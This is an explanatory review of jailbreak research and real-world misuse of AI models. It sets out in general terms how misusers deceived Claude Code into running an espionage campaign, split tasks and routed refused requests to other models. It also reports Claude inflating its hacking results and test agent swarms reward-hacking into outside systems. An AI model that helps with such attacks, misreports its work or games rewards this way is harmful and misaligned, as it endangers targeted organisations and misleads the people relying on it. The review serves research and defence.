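To see whether models are getting safer, researchers have to run the same attacks with the same judge on dated versions, as Chu and colleagues did every two weeks in 2024. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s common test allows a rough comparison. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. This is decent evidence that GPT-5.1 resists these particular attacks better. But researchers developed most of them against older models, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.1 to recognise some of them. The average would then be weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks OpenAI hadn't seen, and one attack from late 2025 still succeeded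 on GPT-5.1 94% of the time.

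## What do misuse cases and developers' own tests show that the papers do not?

People who misuse AI models often manage without the elaborate attacks that papers describe. In the cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published since 2025, many of these people asked for work that looked ordinary, lied about its purpose, or took a refused request to another model. In much of the hacking in these cases, the model worked as an agent for hours at a time. The companies choose which cases to publish, so we can learn from them that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often.

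### Jailbreak prompts from real users

The first studies of real use relied on prompts that people had shared online. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. Users of the sites had identified 1,405 of them, or 9.3%, as jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 had created at least one jailbreak. The 9.3% can't be read as the share of real requests that are jailbreaks, because one of the sources was a site devoted to jailbreaks and a list of shared prompts doesn't show how many people used each one.

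Users of that site, JailbreakChat, could change their votes on a prompt, so *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the balance of votes as a rough record of how well a prompt has worked over time. The most popular prompt on 9 June 2023 was Dev Mode v2. What seems to be the same prompt did barely better than plain requests in the later comparison by Chu and colleagues, though it may have worked better when it was new.

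Later studies use logs of real conversations, which also include attempts that failed. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a tool for finding jailbreaks in logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations) and WildChat (over half a million). These logs don't give the true rate of jailbreak attempts either, because they come from public platforms where people can stay anonymous, and attempts are typically more common there than on commercial services.

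*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) analyzes over two million conversations to study what it takes to write a jailbreak. Its measures include variety of vocabulary, how far the text can be compressed, and human ratings of sophistication. These describe the finished text, but a short, plain prompt may have taken someone an evening of trial and error. A chat log also ends with the model's reply, so it can't show what the person did next.

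### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a single campaign. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

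The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to standard security tools and ran several copies at once. They misled the model about the purpose of the work and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. This deception seems to be a jailbreak even by Mia and colleagues' narrow definition, because it got an agent to do something its developer prohibits. But as Anthropic describes it, the deception resembled the hand-written prompts of 2022 more than the automated searches that many papers study.

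Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided when to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

Agent benchmarks probably wouldn't have predicted this misuse. AgentHarm's tasks are short and plainly harmful, whereas Claude received tasks that each looked harmless and kept track of the campaign over several days. A model could therefore refuse every task in AgentHarm and still do much of this work.

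Claude also made more work for the attackers by exaggerating its results, which they then had to check. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. This resembles the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured, but models also make things up without a jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't compare these errors with Claude's errors in legitimate security work, so it's unclear whether the jailbreak caused them.

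Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, then spent ten days tracing its extent and banning accounts. That response ended the campaign, rather than a refusal by Claude. Most papers measure whether a model refuses a prompt, which is little help in estimating how long an attacker can keep working before the developer notices.

Anthropic has the records of what Claude did, so its account of the model's role is probably reliable. But it saw only the attackers' use of Claude, so the estimate of 80% to 90% may leave out work they did elsewhere. It also published no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, for other companies to look for in their own records. Outsiders largely have to rely on Anthropic's account of who the attackers were and what they stole.

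### What did misusers want, and did they need a jailbreak?

People who misuse AI models seem to want the models to do work for them more often than they want forbidden knowledge. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a hacker and a scam network that tried to make their existing work more efficient and less prone to errors. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about scams and covert influence operations. Few of these people would have had much use for bomb instructions, a frequent subject of the prompts in AdvBench.

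One Russian influence operation mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An Iranian operation used it to polish articles and pitch them to news outlets under the names of seven invented authors. Almost any office worker might ask for similar help, so there is little reason for a model to refuse when it can't identify the user.

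Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a wider range of cases, including hacking, surveillance, fraud, influence operations, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The table shows how the people in six of these cases dealt with Anthropic's restrictions.

| Case | Work given to Claude | How they dealt with the restrictions |
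|---|---|---|
| Russian-run propaganda in the Central African Republic | scripts, contracts, ratings of staff | reworded what Claude objected to, and changed approach after a refusal |
| Platform for virus researchers | software, editing of research | sent requests that Claude would refuse to other models |
| Bird flu research | study design, data analysis | used Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on pox viruses | the entire draft, in about an hour | reached Claude through a reseller; the safety classifiers didn't block the request |
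| Hacking of European political groups | attack tools, code review | used stolen access keys to pass as legitimate customers |
| Purchases for Russian defence customers | price checks, supplier searches | made requests that each looked mundane |

None of these people, except perhaps the propagandist, needed a jailbreak in the sense of a prompt that turns a refusal into an answer. When Claude pointed out that the staff ratings rewarded political loyalty, the propagandist gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. When he asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, it refused, and he then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

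The virus researchers' platform shows that a refusal by one model may achieve little. Anthropic began investigating after its classifier blocked a grant application about making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer built a system that sent sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, with an automated test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a remedy for over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days.

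Someone whose request is refused by one model can try another, and an attack success rate on one model doesn't capture this. If five models refuse a request and a sixth answers it, the person gets an answer without jailbreaking any of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work.

Stolen API keys give attackers another advantage that is seldom covered in jailbreak papers. An API key is a code that a company's software uses to access a model, and it identifies the paying customer. In the political hacking case, one French-speaking attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Banning an account in such a case cuts off a victim, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

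Some misusers do write jailbreaks. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described state-linked hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert in an invented scenario to get its help finding security flaws. (Google calls this "a simple form of prompt injection", another example of the loose terminology.) iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reported that others posed as students in security competitions. These methods are also simple, and a paper proposing them as new attacks would have trouble getting published.

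A criminal may also pay someone else to handle the jailbreak. Google reports that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones. One working method could therefore serve many customers, so the average user's skill may matter less than the best supplier's.

In one case, the single-prompt tests in papers seem closer to real use. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and carries out the taps the model suggests. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a fixed prompt inside the program, written partly to get past the model's safety filters. No attacker is there to rephrase the prompt after a refusal, so its success rate on a single try matters a great deal.

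### How much of the misuse involves agents?

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that misusers most commonly use AI as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. In September, Anthropic wrote that the AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of its hacking cases. These findings are compatible because Google was describing common use, while Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Chat may still account for most misuse, even if agents appear in most of the cases that companies publish.

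However, the use of agents for hacking does seem to have grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, but people still closely directed that kind of work. By September 2026, Anthropic had found agents working more independently, as in the espionage campaign, among every class of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. The French-speaking hacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

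Google has similar evidence from victims. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attack that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in spring 2026. The attacker used several agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The agents looked for weaknesses, fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses without help.

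Anthropic and Google describe the remaining human role differently. Anthropic says some operations ran autonomously for hours or days. Google said the same month that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Part of this disagreement is probably over what counts as autonomous, since people in Anthropic's cases still chose most of the targets and reviewed the results.

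In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next report, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that the group found a system that analysed and exploited weaknesses with no human involved, and that it linked the system to activity against French websites. That is a change from September, though analysing and exploiting weaknesses are only part of a crime.

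In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, a person directed every step of the operation, so more AI autonomy doesn't always mean more harm. Agents mainly make attacks cheaper and faster, which lets attackers go after victims who weren't worth the trouble before.

### Developers' own tests

Developers, unlike outside researchers, can compare their tests with what people do on their services. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to misuse in some tests where the model operates a computer. They sometimes knowingly helped, "in small ways", with work towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

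This is surprising because Opus 4.6 completed very few of the AgentHarm tasks that Li and colleagues gave it. But a model may refuse a plain request and still help when the same goal comes up while it is operating a computer. Gupta and Saha found a similar gap between text and tool use. Anthropic had only recently developed its computer-use tests, and a developer who relied on older ones might have missed the problem. The Axios article gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how common the weakness is.

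Anthropic tests what its models can do in biology to decide how strictly to guard them. Tests in 2025 indicated that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were far from able to help an expert with dangerous research, so their safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic can no longer rule out that its newer models could help experts this way. It therefore restricts a wide range of biology questions on some of them, including some with legitimate uses.

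The bird flu case is a rare example of such a guardrail in practice. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger models. Anthropic judges that the researcher got little more than clerical help. This is decent evidence that a guardrail can limit what a persistent expert gets, which a set of 100 fixed requests can't show. But Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, and a researcher who got the same help from another company's model wouldn't appear in its records.

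The pox virus case shows the limits of the same approach. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in any of its biology cases intended harm. A judge would have trouble labelling such an answer a success or a failure. This difficulty seldom arises with the common request sets, because most of their requests are for things that are obviously wrong.

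Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but people also had less time to try misusing these newer models, and the report would not include any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

### Attacks by agents that nobody jailbroke

In some of the best-known AI security incidents of 2026, swarms of AI agents, including some run by OpenAI, hacked outside systems while being tested. No attacker had prompted them, so these incidents weren't misuse. Gizmodo describes such agents as "reward-hacking", which means pursuing a high score in ways the developers didn't intend.

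Gizmodo distinguishes such swarms from human hackers who use AI as a tool. In the espionage campaign, people wanted to break into particular organisations and deceived a model into helping. The swarm attacks involved no malicious request, and no outsider had written a prompt to get past the agents' safety training, so teaching a model to recognise malicious requests would have helped little.

The two problems can have similar results, and some defences work against both. For example, limiting which computers an agent can reach works regardless of why the agent is trying to reach them. But counting the swarm attacks as jailbreaks would make human attackers look more successful than they were, and calling the espionage campaign "autonomous" can mislead readers into overlooking the people who chose its targets.

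### Why does so little of this reach the academic record?

The papers probably lack this evidence mainly because the companies hold it. University researchers can download the AdvBench benchmark, but they can't get access to a suspected spy's conversations with a model. Sometimes the developer can't read the conversations either. For example, the platform for virus researchers used Claude through a service that kept no record of what its users wrote.

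Companies also have good reasons to withhold what they know. In its biology cases, Anthropic left out the names of institutions and countries, the biological agents and the techniques, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. Publishing exact prompts could also help other attackers. But without such details, other researchers can't repeat the analysis or turn a case into a test.

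Academic publishing may add to the gap, because conferences reward new methods. Lying about one's employer, using a stolen key, and switching to a more permissive model aren't new methods, so researchers have little reason to write about them even if attackers use them every day.

Published cases can't show how common misuse is. OpenAI's June 2025 report contains ten cases but no total from which to calculate a rate. In October 2026, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. If a company publishes more cases one year than the year before, misuse may have grown, or the company may have hired more investigators.

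The cases also include only people who got caught. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operatives' use of AI as a shortcut helped expose them. More careful operators may leave fewer signs, and someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with any developer. Investigators can occasionally find such misuse from its results. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals had used an AI model, probably not Gemini, to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. One clue was an invented severity score in the code.

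Some of these accounts are better confirmed than others. The Russian operatives wrote glowing accounts of their success, and CNA reports that they asked ChatGPT to find events for which they could falsely take credit. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims, but a Peruvian news outlet had reported that one of the school events they described took place. Anthropic's account of the Central African operation began with a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, and those investigators independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

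## What do researchers think the field should work on next?

Many misusers get what they want with simple lies, so another attack paper may add little. Most researchers who have written about priorities want fewer papers that slightly improve a known attack, but they disagree about what should replace them. Some want work on narrow problems with exact definitions. Others want studies of more realistic attackers, which increasingly means attacks on agents, while people who test whether models can help with weapons think chat jailbreaks have become more urgent. Researchers also disagree about how much of an attack to publish.

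### The case against another jailbreak paper

Javier Rando's essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which research groups competed for slightly higher accuracy. He writes that researchers typically take models known to be vulnerable to method X and show that a variant, X′, succeeds 5% more often. We already know that role-play and encodings can jailbreak models, so we learn very little from a new fictional scenario or encoding.

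Rando would still welcome some attack papers. Researchers could break a model or defence whose makers claim it is robust, using requests that its policy actually forbids. They could also find a new kind of weakness or study new threat models, such as agents and models that take images as well as text. Rando excludes attacks that are only slightly changed to get around a patch, because such patches don't fix the underlying weakness.

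The field's measurement problems make his argument stronger, because many tests are too small to distinguish a gain of 5% from chance.

He also points out that researchers still evaluate robustness with the original GCG attack from 2023, not its slightly better successors, though this may be partly habit. In tests by Chu and colleagues, a later random-search attack did much better than GCG, so testing with GCG alone would have made the models look safer than they were. A better attack on a known weakness can help measure robustness if the improvement is large.

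Some of Rando's colleagues replied that researchers are bad judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide which papers are worth writing. He agrees, but still thinks essays like his encourage people to reflect. Others defended incremental work because it draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, though he would rather have those people explore more promising problems. He may underrate how hard that is for beginners, who can check a variation on a known attack against published results but would have nothing to compare with if they invented a threat model.

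Schulhoff, who ran the prompt-injection competition HackAPrompt, which collected over 600,000 attacks, goes further in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He calls offensive research "almost entirely useless" because people can break every new model, though he makes an exception for developers who check the worst their own models can do. Like Zhang, he wants more research on defence, but he doesn't see a promising direction for it. If he is right about that, moving people from attack to defence won't by itself produce better defences.

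### Are the problems well enough defined?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize the field more broadly in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML that first circulated in 2025 under another title. They argue that the problems posed by attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those researchers studied earlier in image classifiers, and that even the earlier problems are mostly unsolved.

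Researchers on image classifiers could at least state their problem exactly. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier f as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the condition under "max" means no pixel may change by more than ε. A common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the full brightness range.

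Little of this carries over to jailbreaks. Nobody has a formula for how harmful a text is, and changes to the input have no natural limit. Image researchers needed a limit because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog isn't an attack. But a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so researchers let the attacker write anything. This makes some technically successful attacks trivial, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text the user supplies.

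Searching for attacks is also harder. Pixel values can change gradually, so a program can follow the slope of L towards a better attack, but there is no halfway point between two words. Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, say that people now find stronger attacks on language models than optimisation programs do, the reverse of what happened with images. Defenders therefore can't automatically generate the worst attacks to test or train against. They also can't prove that a defence stops every attack, because nobody can say what all the possible attacks are.

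Rando and colleagues want researchers to state whether an attack paper is meant to serve real-world security or scientific understanding. For security, a demonstration can be valuable even when nobody can measure the harm precisely, provided the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend a narrow, formal problem, such as one that allows the attacker only a prefix of fixed length or limited changes to a sentence.

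Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, draw a similar conclusion from the field's history. For a decade, they write, researchers pursued good scores without rigorous shared tests, and most defences that had looked effective failed under later evaluations. They want simpler objectives, studied on open models with open attack code. They also discuss objections, including that simple problems may have little to do with real risks, and that agents and rapid progress in capabilities may call for a different approach.

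The distance from real risks seems the most serious of these objections. Image researchers had the kind of problem that Schwinn and colleagues recommend, and a decade of work didn't produce a robust solution. But because the problem was precisely defined, they could tell that the proposed defences had failed. Researchers often can't tell whether a jailbreak defence has failed, because a different judge or set of requests might change the result.

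Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Rando and colleagues, so the best objections are probably the ones they discuss themselves. One is that researchers deliberately moved from toy problems to real security, and the work is harder because it is more ambitious. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier has to give the right label in every context, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign split up their tasks in this way.

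They also consider the view that models are already becoming safer. They accept that typical attacks may work less often but say the worst case has barely improved, so their title overstates their argument. The results from *Jailbreak Foundry* fit that argument, since its attacks worked much less often on GPT-5.1 than on older models, but one still almost always succeeded.

How discouraging this is depends on the goal. There has been very little progress toward a model that nobody can jailbreak, but there may have been a good deal toward making jailbreaks too difficult or expensive for most attackers. Rando and colleagues worry about the second approach because companies pursue it with layers of undisclosed filters, which outsiders can't test properly. They also expect rare failures to matter more as models become more capable.

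The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, because the same people were involved in several of them. Rando wrote the essay and is joint first author of the ICML paper. Casper gave him feedback on the essay and worked on Schwinn and colleagues' paper. Xhonneux also worked on the Schwinn paper, as well as on Beyer and colleagues' critique of evaluations.

### Do researchers study the wrong attackers?

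*How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 ICML workshop talk, blames poor threat models for the field's skewed priorities. People can easily write jailbreaks by hand, unlike the tiny changes that fool an image classifier. Yet attacks that rely on advanced optimisation take up a disproportionate share of the literature, and researchers seldom ask whether the jailbreaks they find matter for safety. They have also mostly ignored attackers who hold a conversation with the model, although such attackers are very common.

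The speaker adds that developers have moved away from judgemental refusals. OpenAI's change of training target for GPT-5 is an example. A test that expects a refusal may therefore count an answer as a successful jailbreak even if the developer's current policy allows it.

The talk's abstract gives no figure for what share of the literature would be proportionate. But the complaint about conversations is well supported, since the widely used comparisons leave them out. The misuse cases that developers have published also include many people who lied or reworded a request, and show few signs that anyone ran an optimisation program.

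Optimised attacks are still worth studying because a researcher can run the same program on next year's model and compare the results. This is hard to do with a group of people, who learn from each attempt and vary in skill. One compromise is to have a language model conduct the conversation with the target model. Researchers can rerun the attacking model with the same settings and budget, though it may miss tricks that people would think of.

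### The case for moving to agents

Rando's essay and the ICML talk both treat agents as a priority. Most obviously, studying agents would let researchers examine harmful actions as well as harmful text. The research would also be closer to what real attackers do, because agents carried out much of the hacking in the cases that developers have published.

Agents could also make success easier to measure. Rando and colleagues observe that the attacker's goal in a prompt injection is often clear. If the goal is to make an agent send an unauthorised email, researchers can check whether it sent one, without needing a judge to decide how harmful a piece of text is. But in their overview of seven kinds of difficulty, Rando and colleagues assign the same six to prompt injections as to jailbreaks, including the difficulty of defining success.

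Schulhoff argues that agents are also harder to defend. A developer can train a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but a mail assistant has to send some emails, so it must work out which ones, and an attacker can try to confuse it. He says his own studies found agents much easier to attack, but the essay gives no figures. He sells security courses and red-teaming services (tests in which people attack a client's system), so he benefits if companies worry about agents.

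His reasoning is plausible, but his main example is an email in which an outsider has planted instructions. That example supports research on injection more directly than research on users who jailbreak their own agents. Some of those users do raise the same difficulty, though, because an agent that may look up customer records for legitimate reasons has to recognise when a user has invented a reason.

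Building the test environment takes the most effort. Rando and colleagues think a rigorous test needs a realistic agent with working tools, and each added task takes considerable work. Many researchers avoid that work by having a language model imitate the environment and judge the result. Researchers also often can't see an agent's intermediate outputs, so they have trouble improving an attack that fails halfway through.

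Rando and colleagues mention a shortage of open models that work well as agents, citing a 2024 benchmark. The shortage is probably less of an obstacle now, since Li and colleagues ran several open-weight models as agents in 2026.

Comparing results is harder as well. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, permissions and surrounding software, so two groups that build their own agents around the same model may get different results. Rando's call for new threat models conflicts with Schwinn and colleagues' call for reproducible results, because new kinds of agents are among the hardest things to test reproducibly. Shared environments such as AgentDojo help, but developers may train on their tasks.

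Standards organisations have partly separated work on jailbreaks from work on agents. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes an agentic workstream developing a reliability standard, while the consortium's jailbreak benchmark leaves agents out. Excluding agents keeps the benchmark simple, but it could mean that neither the benchmark nor the standard covers attacks on an agent by its own user.

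Finally, research on jailbreaking agents could help criminals more directly than research on chat models. A jailbroken hacking agent can do hours of work for a criminal, while a chat model only provides text that the criminal still has to act on. Publishing a method that works on real systems would also save other attackers the trouble of finding one. Researchers can reduce this danger by using invented companies and simulated tools, but they give up some of the realism that made agents attractive to study.

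### The case for continuing with chat

MLCommons (2026) defends tests of single-message attacks because these attacks require only the public prompt interface and still expose weaknesses in products. The larger argument is that jailbreaks now give access to more dangerous knowledge. A few years ago, a would-be attacker could learn little from a jailbroken model that a search engine couldn't provide, but newer models contain much more knowledge about weapons and hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models to get help designing explosives and planning attacks.

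In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help with harmful requests. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components, wrote software that recombines them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

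| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |

Cost is a more useful measure here than an attack success rate because it accounts for attackers' ability to keep trying. But the estimate depends on FAR.AI's own software, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could find many more jailbreaks. Its researchers also held back some attacks. Five days after FAR.AI published these results, Gleave, who runs the organisation, and Barton-Cooper wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. So someone may already have broken a model even when the estimated cost of doing so is high.

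The results are good evidence that chat jailbreaks still matter, but weaker evidence that researchers need to invent more of them. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, and that other developers use those defences in their products. If so, the developers of the weaker models mainly need to adopt existing protections. Regular public testing could push them to do this, but by Rando's standards, recombining known attacks would make a weak research paper.

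FAR.AI also argues that security depends on the weakest capable model within reach, since an attacker refused by one model can switch to another. Schulhoff tells companies that run a simple chatbot on someone else's model not to bother with guardrails against harmful text, because users could get that text elsewhere. In his view, only the model's developer can prevent the model from helping with weapons. This seems largely right for weapons, although a company may have other reasons to stop its chatbot from producing hate speech.

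Research on chat jailbreaks can partly serve research on agents. Some chat attacks also work on agents, so chat tests are an easy way to find candidates. Researchers still have to try those attacks on an agent to learn whether it would finish the harmful task or whether its permissions would stop it.

### How much of an attack should researchers publish?

Researchers who want reproducible results tend to favour openness. Schwinn and colleagues want open attack code, and the JailbreakBench team requires it from anyone who submits an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s results support them, since rebuilding an attack from the paper alone often gave a quite different success rate from the one reported. Many researchers compromise. For example, *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) calls open research on attacks necessary for better defences, but gives only aggregate results,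 leaves out successful prompts and covers only open-weight models.

Maple and colleagues withhold much more of their MLCommons benchmark. They worry that published attacks would help criminals and that developers could train models on the test prompts or tune them to satisfy the judge. The second concern applies even to prompts that would be useless to criminals.

| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
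|---|---|---|
| Results | overall grade for each model; results by harm and by type of attack, averaged over all models | each model's results by harm and by type of attack |
| Attacks | the broad categories | the specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| Judge | its stages, scoring rules and error rates | the models it uses, their instructions and the decision thresholds |

Because a published result can't be withdrawn, Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the typical harm. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. They were just as cautious about child sexual exploitation at first, but child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so they plan to publish those results in later versions.

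Some of the secrecy is due to weak data. Maple and colleagues decided to publish a model's results for a particular harm only with a margin of error, and they can't yet calculate one that includes the judge's mistakes. Because there are so few original requests per harm and the judge is unreliable, a detailed ranking could mislead buyers even if it didn't help criminals.

The rules probably protect the test more than the public. The attacks come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and FAR.AI says that anyone can find the components of some effective jailbreaks online in about 15 minutes. A list of which attacks work best on which model would still save an attacker some effort. The rules also mean that most readers have to take the results on trust. Maple and colleagues offer controlled access to auditors, but they mention only one review of the attack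 code, by an organisation that already belongs to MLCommons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a serious jailbreak. For jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require a non-disclosure agreement that can keep a researcher silent indefinitely, even after a fix. Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Other developers may not respond at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that its model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

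They propose time-limited embargoes, which have long been normal in software security. The researcher would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. The researcher could also warn governments and other affected developers immediately. A third party would eventually receive the reports, grade them and publish statistics. Their model is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Both authors find jailbreaks for work and would benefit from these rules, but the silence they describe also keeps useful information from other developers.

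An embargo works best if the developer can fix the problem before it ends. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work and don't suit this kind of disclosure programme, and Schulhoff thinks a developer can almost never be sure of having fixed one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if they are right, a developer can't update every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For those models, a researcher may have to withhold an attack's details for much longer than a few months.

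People also need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough for such treatment. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that rates jailbreaks that help with hacking from zero to three on four measures: how much the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak enables, how easy it is to find, and how easy it is to use. The attacker's gain counts most, so a jailbreak that only provides what cheap criminal services already sell gets a low rating. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

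A shared scale could help researchers choose what to work on, because a trivial jailbreak wouldn't be rated as important just for having a slightly higher success rate. But Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If those companies also apply the scale to their own models, they will still be grading themselves, a practice that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to end.
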